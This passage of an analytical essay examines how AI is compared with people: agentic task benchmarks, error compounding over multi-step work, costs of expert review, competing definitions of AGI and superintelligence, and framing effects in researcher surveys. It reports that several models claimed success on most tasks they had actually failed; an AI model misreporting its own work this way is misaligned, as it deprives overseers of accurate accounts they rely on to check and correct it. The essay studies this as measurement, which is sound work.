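It would be a mistake to conclude that Astra is worse than an office worker at these tasks. Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder when models found them too easy, and a person who has to process 12 emails under a list of exceptions will sometimes miss one. They checked that the tasks were possible by giving models hints about which software commands to use, and even small models then scored about 80% to 100%. That shows the tasks can be done, but not how often people would do them correctly. (Artificial Analysis publishes its own AutomationBench-AA scores, which give partial credit and so can't be compared with these.)

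OpenAI's figures on its own research are also success rates. In a November 2026 post on research acceleration, the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The only human comparison is the estimate of how long a task would take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) takes a similar approach, rating models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so the increase could partly reflect a better sense of what agents can do.

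| Test | Human side of the comparison | What counts as success | Best result given above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One professional's work per task | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | 84.9%, April 2026 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | None | Judges prefer the AI's work to another AI's | 1866 Elo, November 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | One freelancer's successful work per project | Work at least as good, which a client would accept | 2.5%, October 2025 |
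| AutomationBench | None | Every check on the final result passes | 41.4%, September 2026 |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Estimated working time only | The agent finishes without help | 46%, October 2026 |

### Twenty steps in a row

A model that beats professionals at every task in a test might still be unable to do their jobs, because many jobs consist of linked tasks. If a piece of work takes 20 steps in a row and each has an independent 90% chance of success, all 20 succeed only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time gets all 20 right 82% of the time.

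Checking can greatly improve these odds. If someone catches every failed step and lets the model try once more, with the same 90% chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the model finishes the job in 82% of cases. With two retries per step, it finishes in 98%.

Retrying a failed step helps only if the check finds the mistake. If the check catches half of the mistakes, one retry per failed step raises the success rate from 12% to about 32%. In Shepard and Salimans' tests, models were poor at checking their own work. Claude Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. If a model missed the same share of its failed steps and had no other check, one retry would raise the success rate from 12% to only between 15% and 21%.

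Retrying also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely, but a model that misreads an instruction will probably misread it again. And while a program can rerun a test on new code any number of times, some steps, such as sending an email to a customer, can't be undone.

So the argument from 20 steps is strong where mistakes are hard to notice or undo. It is weak in mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the work, and this may be one reason AI has advanced so quickly there. It is also weak for jobs made up of separate tasks. An assistant who answers 20 unrelated enquiries with a 90% success rate gets about 18 right, and the two mistakes don't affect the other answers.

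### Context, choosing the task and responsibility

A GDPval task includes a full description of what to do and the files needed. In most jobs, figuring out what to do and what files are needed is part of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the detail in the requests matters by cutting them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. The experiment would have been more informative if professionals had also worked from the short requests, since they would presumably have done worse too, especially without a colleague to ask.

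OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval gives a model one attempt, so it doesn't test whether the model can improve its work over several drafts. The benchmark also excludes tasks that require talking to other people, using a company's own software or drawing on unwritten knowledge. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, by weight, were digital, so up to 40% of the work in some occupations isn't tested. For example, the benchmark covers a sound technician's stage plan, but not setting up the stage or finding out why a microphone has failed during a show.

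Someone also has to decide which tasks are worth doing. Even at OpenAI, where agents do much of the research work, people set the priorities and choose which ideas to pursue, as Fortune (2026) reported in September. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* says that, of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. It adds that OpenAI has not shown that more hours of agent work produce proportionally more science, partly because the researchers' computing power grew at the same time.

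Doing a task well is different from being responsible for the result. A client who gets bad advice from an accountant can complain, refuse to pay or go to court, and the accountant has a reputation to lose. If an AI does the work, a person or company still has to answer for it and will usually want to check it first, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than the accountant. This limits how much of the job an employer can hand over, but it isn't evidence against the claim that AI is better at the task.

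### When worse work is the better choice

The tests above mostly measure quality, but GDPval also has figures for time and cost.

Professionals took an average of 404 minutes over each of the 220 GDPval tasks, at a cost of $361 in wages. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. But that comparison ignores the expert who has to check the result, which took 109 minutes on average. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore calculate the time for a more realistic procedure, in which the expert tries the model once, reviews its work and redoes the task if the work isn't good enough:

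*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

*M* is the model's time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the share of tasks where the model's work is good enough, and *H* is the expert's time to do the task alone. GPT-5's work counts as good enough only when it did well against the professional's, which was 39% of the time. The total time is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without AI. The cost falls from $361 to about $307.

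GPT-5 saved professionals time and money even though it lost most of its comparisons with them. By this formula, an expert who tries a model first breaks even on time if the model's work is good enough on only about 28% of tasks. GPT-4o's work was good enough on 12.5%, so trying it first made the expert slower.

The calculation probably understates the savings, because work can lose to an expert's and still be usable. When graders looked again at GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. They rated most of the rest as acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, or even as better. By those ratings, roughly four fifths of GPT-5's work overall was usable. If the expert accepted all the usable work, the average time would fall to about 186 minutes, less than half the time the expert needs alone.

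As models improve, checking their work takes up most of the expert's time. Even a perfect model that worked instantly would make the expert only 3.7 times as fast (404 / 109) if each review still took 109 minutes. Experts might review faster with practice, or they might stop checking.

Using GPT-5 without reviewing its work would save about $360 a task. But around 3% of its losses to professionals, or a little under 2% of all its work, were catastrophic, for instance because it gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. Such mistakes would wipe out the savings if they cost more than about $20,000 each on average, assuming that the professionals made none. The risk is probably worth taking for a stage plan but not for a diagnosis.

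The Remote Labor Index measures savings using what Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation. This is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if a client uses AI wherever it succeeds at a lower price and pays freelancers for the rest. The projects are worth about $144,000 in total, and half cost $200 or less. If AI completed six $200 projects, or 2.5% of the projects, for almost nothing, the total cost would fall by about 0.8%. The measure leaves out the cost of checking which projects AI completed successfully.

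Many people who use AI for professional work would never have hired a professional. Someone who can't afford $361 for an expert's report is choosing between the AI's version and none. For that person, the AI can be worth using even if the expert's report would always be better.

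## Definitions of AGI and superintelligence: which people and which tasks

Most definitions of AGI and superintelligence compare a machine with people, but they differ in which people and which tasks they use. In some, the standard is the typical adult; in others, it is the typical professional, the best expert alive or an entire research field. A system that handles everyday tasks as well as most people could meet one definition of AGI and fall far short of another.

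The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that these differences between definitions mattered little while AI was far from meeting any of them. But AI's abilities are very uneven, so it could meet one definition long before it meets another. If AI had improved evenly, a system might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

### Machines beyond any person

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would outperform every person at every intellectual task. Good argued that designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design an even better one.

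That argument requires only a machine that designs machines better than anyone, which is less than the definition provides. But people design machines in teams. In the late 1990s, it took about 400 engineers to produce a new computer chip, according to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). A machine that surpassed each of those engineers might still design chips less well than the whole team.

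The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He says that companies and the scientific community don't qualify, even though they can do things that no individual can. His reasons are that they aren't single intellects and that they are worse than one brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. Under this definition, a superintelligence doesn't necessarily have to outperform a company.

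*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a higher bar, defining artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. The comparison group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI has to do better in a tenth of the time or less. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 person-years of work, while the ASI would have at most one year. The date matters because better tools would make the experts harder to beat. Without a limit on tools, they could in theory build a superintelligence to solve the problem.

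Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent if adding a large group of people would not improve its results. They rejected this partly because people might keep improving with AI's help, which could make the standard much harder to meet.

The phrases "far surpass" and "much smarter" leave the margin unspecified. The AI Futures group, in a definition listed in Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, requires a superintelligence to lead the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In chess, if the median professional is rated 2500, Magnus Carlsen's 2804 is a lead of 304 points, so the machine needs 2804 + 608 = 3412. Stockfish, at 3792, is well above that, if ratings for people and programs are on roughly the same scale. Most tasks have no such scale. On a test marked out of 100, if the median professional scores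 60 and the best person 90, a superintelligence would have to score 150.

The wording also matters in politics. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. It has more than 71,000 signatures. The introduction describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the call for a ban uses the word "superintelligence" without defining it. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, and Elon Musk has forecast that AI will reach these two levels several years apart. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) shortened the description to AI "vastly more capable than humans", which leaves out the word "all"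 and the tasks.

### AGI, from ordinary tasks to the whole human range

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which humans, but for paid work the natural comparison is with the people who do it. Todd takes the definition to mean that, for almost any job, an employer would rather hire an AI than a person. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "generally smarter than humans", which leaves out autonomy and work.

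Economic value provides a way to measure "most", which most definitions lack. But AI can change the value of the work it does. Suppose people do work worth $100, AI takes over $60 of it, and the price of that part falls by 90%. At the old prices, AI does 60% of the work by value. At the new prices, it does $6 worth out of $46, or 13%. If the definition uses current prices, a system could therefore qualify as AGI when it arrives and no longer qualify after the price of its work falls.

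Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, defines "minimal AGI" as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His "full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognitive ability, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies.

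In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus quotes a post in which Legg describes AGI as "better than typical human performance" on virtually all cognitive tasks "that humans can typically do". This limits both the people and the tasks, so it excludes surgery and Hungarian poetry, which most people can't do. Marcus objects that it changes the standard from what the two had publicly discussed a year earlier.

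Legg's proposed test is strict about reliability. The system has to pass every typical task. Teams of people with full access to its workings then search for weaknesses for months, and they must find none. A search of this kind exposed a weakness in how KataGo plays Go.

Demis Hassabis sets a much higher standard by requiring all human cognitive abilities. The News' *New AGI benchmark* reports that he suggests testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hardly anyone alive in 1911 could have passed that test. If AGI needs every ability that any human has shown, the standard is the pooled abilities of the whole species. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says that Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities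 of the human brain, without specifying whose brain.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". Its test covers ten areas of ability, taken from a leading psychological model of human intelligence, and each counts for 10% of the score. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. AGI requires 100%, so a strength in one area can't make up for a weakness in another.

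Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring abilities that well-educated people often have, not everyone's combined knowledge. But even if each ability is common, very few people can have all of them. If 90% of well-educated adults have each of 50 abilities, independently of one another, only about 0.5% have all 50. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many well-educated adults could answer one of these, but I doubt many could answer all three. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it had 57% of a typical educated adult's abilities. To make that comparison, someone would have to give educated adults the same test.

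### The median of skilled adults

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines AGI on a scale rather than by a single threshold. It grades a system by how well it performs and by whether it does so in a narrow area or across a wide range of tasks.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
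| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional ("Virtuoso" until an update) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaFold |

"Skilled" means that the AI is compared, on each task, with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent AGI" therefore has to match the median chemist at chemistry, the median Hungarian translator at translating Hungarian, and so on for most other cognitive tasks. No person comes close to meeting this standard, although "50th percentile" sounds average.

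The word "skilled" is easy to overlook. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but their own rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) restates the levels as the share of "people", rather than skilled people, that a system outperforms. It also sets the superhuman threshold at more than 100%, which is impossible to reach. Genewein and colleagues equate Competent AGI with the median human and call it roughly as intelligent as a single person, but the median human can't translate Hungarian at all. Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both DeepMind papers, so even people who helped write the definition don't always keep to its comparison group.

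Morris and colleagues don't settle which tasks count. They leave out physical tasks, but say a system must be able to learn new skills and recognize when to ask for help. Their levels refer to "most" tasks, but they expect a future test to set its pass mark at a very high percentage. They think it would probably be below 100%, because people aren't consistent at everything either.

| Definition | People | Tasks |
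|---|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | Every person, however clever | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom: superintelligence | The best individuals | Practically every field |
| Future of Life Institute: superintelligence | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues: ASI | Large groups of experts | Virtually all human activities |
| OpenAI's Charter: AGI | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work |
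| Legg: minimal AGI | Typical people | Cognitive tasks people typically do |
| Hassabis: AGI | The whole human range | All cognitive abilities |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: AGI | A well-educated adult | Ten areas of cognitive ability |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | The median skilled adult at each task | Most cognitive tasks |

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a way to make such comparisons. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of these. The procedure has three steps:

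1. Test the AI on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be unpublished, vary in difficulty and format, and pass an independent audit.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. They get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people the AI outperforms.

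The result is a profile of ten percentages instead of one total. Burnell and colleagues want to capture the full range of human ability, but they would include only people with a secondary education because many real-world tasks depend on things people learn at school. Their sample would be much more representative than SuperGLUE's crowdworkers or the people who tried ARC-AGI-3 in San Francisco.

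The memory faculty includes specialist knowledge such as law and medicine, where this comparison group is much easier to beat than skilled adults. The result also depends on which faculties count toward the score. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately.

They describe three possible profiles. A system below the median on any of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Even then, they would want further evidence before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

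Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half may be different each time, as with persons A to E. If the faculties were independent, a system just above every median would match only about one person in 1,024 on all ten.

The claim about the 99th percentile is easier to defend. If at most 1% of people beat the system on each of the ten faculties, then at most 10% beat it on one or more. The system therefore matches or outperforms at least 90% of people on all ten, however the faculties are related.

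### Why the best score in a sample is hard to use

In a footnote, Burnell and colleagues mention a stronger test that would require the system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty. They object that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

Percentiles don't have this problem. In a random sample of 1,000 people, about ten should score above the population's true 99th percentile. The number varies by chance, but it is between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time. So, with about 96% confidence, the true 99th percentile lies between the 17th-highest and 4th-highest scores in the sample, whatever the shape of the distribution.

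No similar calculation puts an upper limit on the best score in the population. Someone outside the sample might score slightly or vastly higher than its best member. To estimate how much higher, researchers have to make assumptions about the shape of the distribution at its extreme, where they have the least data.

The bootstrap, a standard way to measure uncertainty, also fails here. It draws many new samples from the original one, allowing repeats, and checks how much the result changes. The top scorer appears in about 63% of the new samples, which have the same maximum as the original. The other 37% usually have a lower maximum, and none can have a higher one. The method therefore suggests that the original maximum might be too high, when the real worry is that it is too low.

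### Standards that most people would fail

Some critics object that strict definitions of AGI exclude people, the only general intelligences we know. If Hassabis's definition requires every ability that any human has, it excludes everyone. Even a standard that sounds average excludes most people.

Half of all people are above the median in any one ability. If ten abilities were independent, the share above the median in all ten would be

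(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

or about 0.1%. In reality, people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, which raises the share. But it can't exceed half, because only half are above the median even in one ability, and it reaches half only if the same people are in the top half every time.

If scores are normally distributed and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, exactly 1/11 of people, or about 9%, are above the median in all ten abilities. Each score, measured from its average, is then the sum of a general part shared by all ten abilities and a specific part that varies just as much. A person is above the median in everything if the general part with its sign reversed is lower than all ten specific parts. These eleven numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the lowest. With a correlation of 0.3, the share is only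 about 4%.

A machine that reached the median in all ten abilities would do something that more than 90% of people can't, even with a correlation of 0.5 between the abilities. If "human-level" is meant to describe an ordinary person's generality, the objection is a good one. A definition that requires more can make AI look further from human level than it is.

The usual reply is that a single system that is supposed to replace accountants, translators and teachers has to do what all of them do, so it is fair to expect a wider range from it than from one person. An accountant doesn't need to translate Hungarian, because someone else can. Todd also finds it uninteresting that AI can beat randomly selected people, because employers hire specialists.

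This reply justifies a high standard for claims about replacing workers, but not for every use of the term AGI. Even to replace workers, one system may not need the whole range, because a company could use several specialised systems, just as it now employs several specialised people. Hendrycks and colleagues make a useful distinction when they say their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

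### Definitions that don't depend on people

Other critics think the definitions are too centred on humans. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and his co-authors argue that evolution made human intelligence specialised and that people can't see their own blind spots, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. On this view, a machine that matched every human ability still wouldn't be general. Hassabis and Musk have responded that people who make similar arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence.

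Universal intelligence has a mathematical definition, which Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007 and which Genewein and colleagues use as a loose guide. It averages a system's performance over all tasks that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is how well system π does at task μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit of length halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count most. The formula needs no comparison group and gives no special weight to tasks that people care about. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every task.

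LeCun and his co-authors propose judging systems by how quickly they learn new tasks rather than by the skills they already have. They define "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. The definition doesn't specify which humans the system must exceed or who decides what is important.

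### When the wording has legal force

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, but its licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board could decide when AGI had arrived. This arrangement gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI as a system capable of earning about $100 billion in profits for early investors. That standard is easier to check than "outperform humans", but it doesn't compare the system with people. A narrow system could meet it by earning enough, and a highly capable system might not meet it if OpenAI gave the system away.

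In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, even if AGI came first, though some other terms still depended on the panel's decision. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that by September 2026 the term no longer triggered anything in the contract. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him as calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A company has much less at stake in claiming AGI in that sense than in making a claim that would end its partner's licence.

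In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad goals, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

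The bill's definition sets a much lower bar for performance relative to humans than Bostrom's does. A system only has to match human performance on most tasks, and the bill doesn't specify which humans. Many researchers would call a system that performs at that level AGI. The conditions about autonomy and self-modification make the bill's definition stricter in other ways, but they concern what the system might do, not whether it outperforms anyone.

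*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that policymakers watch for specific dangerous abilities instead of waiting for AGI. It lists sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. The paper points out that a system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes. These abilities are easier to test than general intelligence, although a regulator would still have to decide which virologists to use as the standard for expert level.

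## Surveys of AI researchers: how the wording moves the forecast

A forecast of when AI will outperform humans depends on which event the forecaster has in mind, and a large survey shows how much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. About 15% of those contacted took part, most for a $50 reward. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI's future would not be especially likely to respond.

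The survey also tests the effect of wording, because respondents were randomly assigned different versions of some questions. If two of these groups give very different answers, the wording is the most likely cause.

### Every task or every occupation

One group of 1,714 researchers forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

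The first group's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 and the second group's in 2116.

These dates aren't medians of people's answers. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to them. They then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (1/n) × Σᵢ Fᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i assigns to the event happening by year t, and n is the number of people. The published date is the year when the average, F(t), reaches 50%.

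The 69-year gap is puzzling because high-level machine intelligence seems to include full automation of labour. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in every occupation. Full automation should therefore be at least as likely as high-level machine intelligence by any given year, but the forecasts put it later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the two groups' forecasts can't both be right.

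The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*), the 2022 survey, and a fourth round from December 2024, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes.

| Survey | Every task, 50% chance | All occupations, 50% chance | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
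| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

### What might explain the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. One is that only the group forecasting tasks was asked to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This could explain the whole gap only if the other group expected wars or other disasters to delay AI by decades, which seems unlikely.

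The other difference is that the occupations group considered particular jobs first. They forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a difficult job may well be more cautious than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

Other answers in the survey give this explanation some support. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, but only 24 years to do every task better than people. They again gave a specific hard task a later date than the category that seems to contain it. The difference is small, though, and beating human workers arguably doesn't require solving problems they have failed to solve.

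The researchers also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and extended that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 for every task and far below the 93 for every occupation. So thinking about something concrete doesn't always produce a late date. It may matter that these people were thinking about progress they had seen, while the occupations group was thinking about obstacles.

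Respondents may also think machines could do every task in an occupation and still not do the job, because someone has to decide what needs doing and answer for the result. But deciding what needs doing is also a task, so this explains the gap only if respondents interpreted "every task" narrowly. That is plausible, but the survey didn't test it.

The preprint offers two more suggestions, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues left out of the 2025 journal version. One is that "occupation" brings physical work to mind and "task" doesn't. The survey gives some evidence against this. When respondents named jobs that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56), and no category of mainly manual work was in the top five. Respondents also expected a machine to be able to wire a new house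 within 17 years.

The other suggestion is that people forecast when employers would replace workers, despite the instruction not to. Experts do distinguish between AI being capable of a job and being adopted for it. In ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), Shane Legg of Google DeepMind says that AGI might come within a few years but that deploying it is "decades away", because AI has to become cheaper and robotics has to mature. If some respondents had adoption in mind, their dates could be decades later as a result.

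Averaging the forecasts may magnify the gap, whatever its cause. Suppose 30% of respondents think an event will practically never happen. The average reaches 50% only when the other 70% put the chance at about 71% (0.5 / 0.7). If the sceptics make up 40%, the rest have to reach 83%, which could take them many more years. The dates when the average reaches 10% would hardly move, and in the 2023 survey they were only ten years apart (2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations). So a fairly modest rise in the share of sceptics could produce much of the gap, although this doesn't explain why the word "occupation" would create more sceptics.

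The earlier questions about particular jobs are probably the best-supported explanation, but the evidence is thin. A future survey could test it by asking about all occupations without those questions first, and by including the sentence about disruption in both versions.

### Asking for a year or a probability

The researchers also varied how they asked for forecasts. They asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years.

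The forecast from people who supplied dates reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and the forecast from people who supplied probabilities reached it after 34. Someone who expects a 50% chance within 17 years should give more than 50% for 20 years, but the second group's average answer for 20 years must have been below 50%, since its curve didn't reach 50% until year 34.

Both versions define the event the same way, so this is a framing effect in the strict sense. The effect also appeared in 2016 and 2022, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, describes the two formats as "known to lead to significantly different forecasts". Asking about 10, 20 and 40 years may cause part of the difference by suggesting that four decades is a reasonable time to wait. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The headline date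 of 2047 is a compromise between one group that said about 2040 and another that said about 2057.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the forecast date for AI outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer. Changing the answer format moved the date by 17 years, and changing "task" to "occupation" moved it by 69. A single forecast date is therefore not very informative without the question's wording. Changes over time are more informative if the wording stays the same.

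### How the dates look now

The 2024 forecasts, 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, were nearly two years old when the survey team published them in September 2026. They come from 1,580 researchers, a response rate of 10%. Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the team sampled from.

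The 2023 forecasts on mathematics look much too slow where events have tested them. Respondents expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2050, but AI systems played the main part in solving two of those problems in the autumn of 2026, three years after the survey. The question required a solution "without more input from humans", though, and people did steer the work on both. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. AI experts had predicted too little progress, superforecasters and the public even less, and the heads of AI companies slightly too much.

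The date for "every task" depends on the last task at which AI comes to outperform humans, which could be something like repairing old plumbing. Progress in mathematics has little bearing on that kind of work, so it doesn't show that 2042 is also much too late.

The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, many of them early in their AI careers, who used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence. Half of them expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040.

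A smaller survey from October 2026 shows how the answers change with a less demanding definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of these, 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Only 5.9% said superintelligence already existed, which the survey defined as a system well ahead of the best human experts across a wide range of fields. Unlike the gap between tasks and occupations, this difference makes sense, since superintelligence is harder to achieve.

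Wording can also distort a forecast after people have answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents results from a panel of AI experts, originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. If they were all certain that exactly 23% would choose it, they would also be certain that most of the panel would not. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the mistake.

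### Legg's forecast and Erdil's

Individual forecasters also differ over which event they are predicting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 newsletter article, thezvi writes that "different people are talking about different things" and distinguishes AI that can automate all AI research from AI that can do every digital task.

Two well-known forecasts that month seemed far apart. Digg reported that Legg gave a 65% chance that "minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, would arrive before 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher and co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, gave his forecast in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

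| Forecast | Event | Chance or date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Legg, December 2025 | Full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task | 50% by 2042 |
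| AI researchers, December 2024 | All occupations | 50% by 2098 |

One person could consistently hold both the 65% and the 20% forecasts, because Erdil's event should be much less likely than Legg's, even with an extra year. Legg's event requires AI to match typical people at typical tasks, while Erdil's requires it to beat the best specialists and to do so in a particular way. AI that overtook every expert through steady progress wouldn't meet Erdil's definition.

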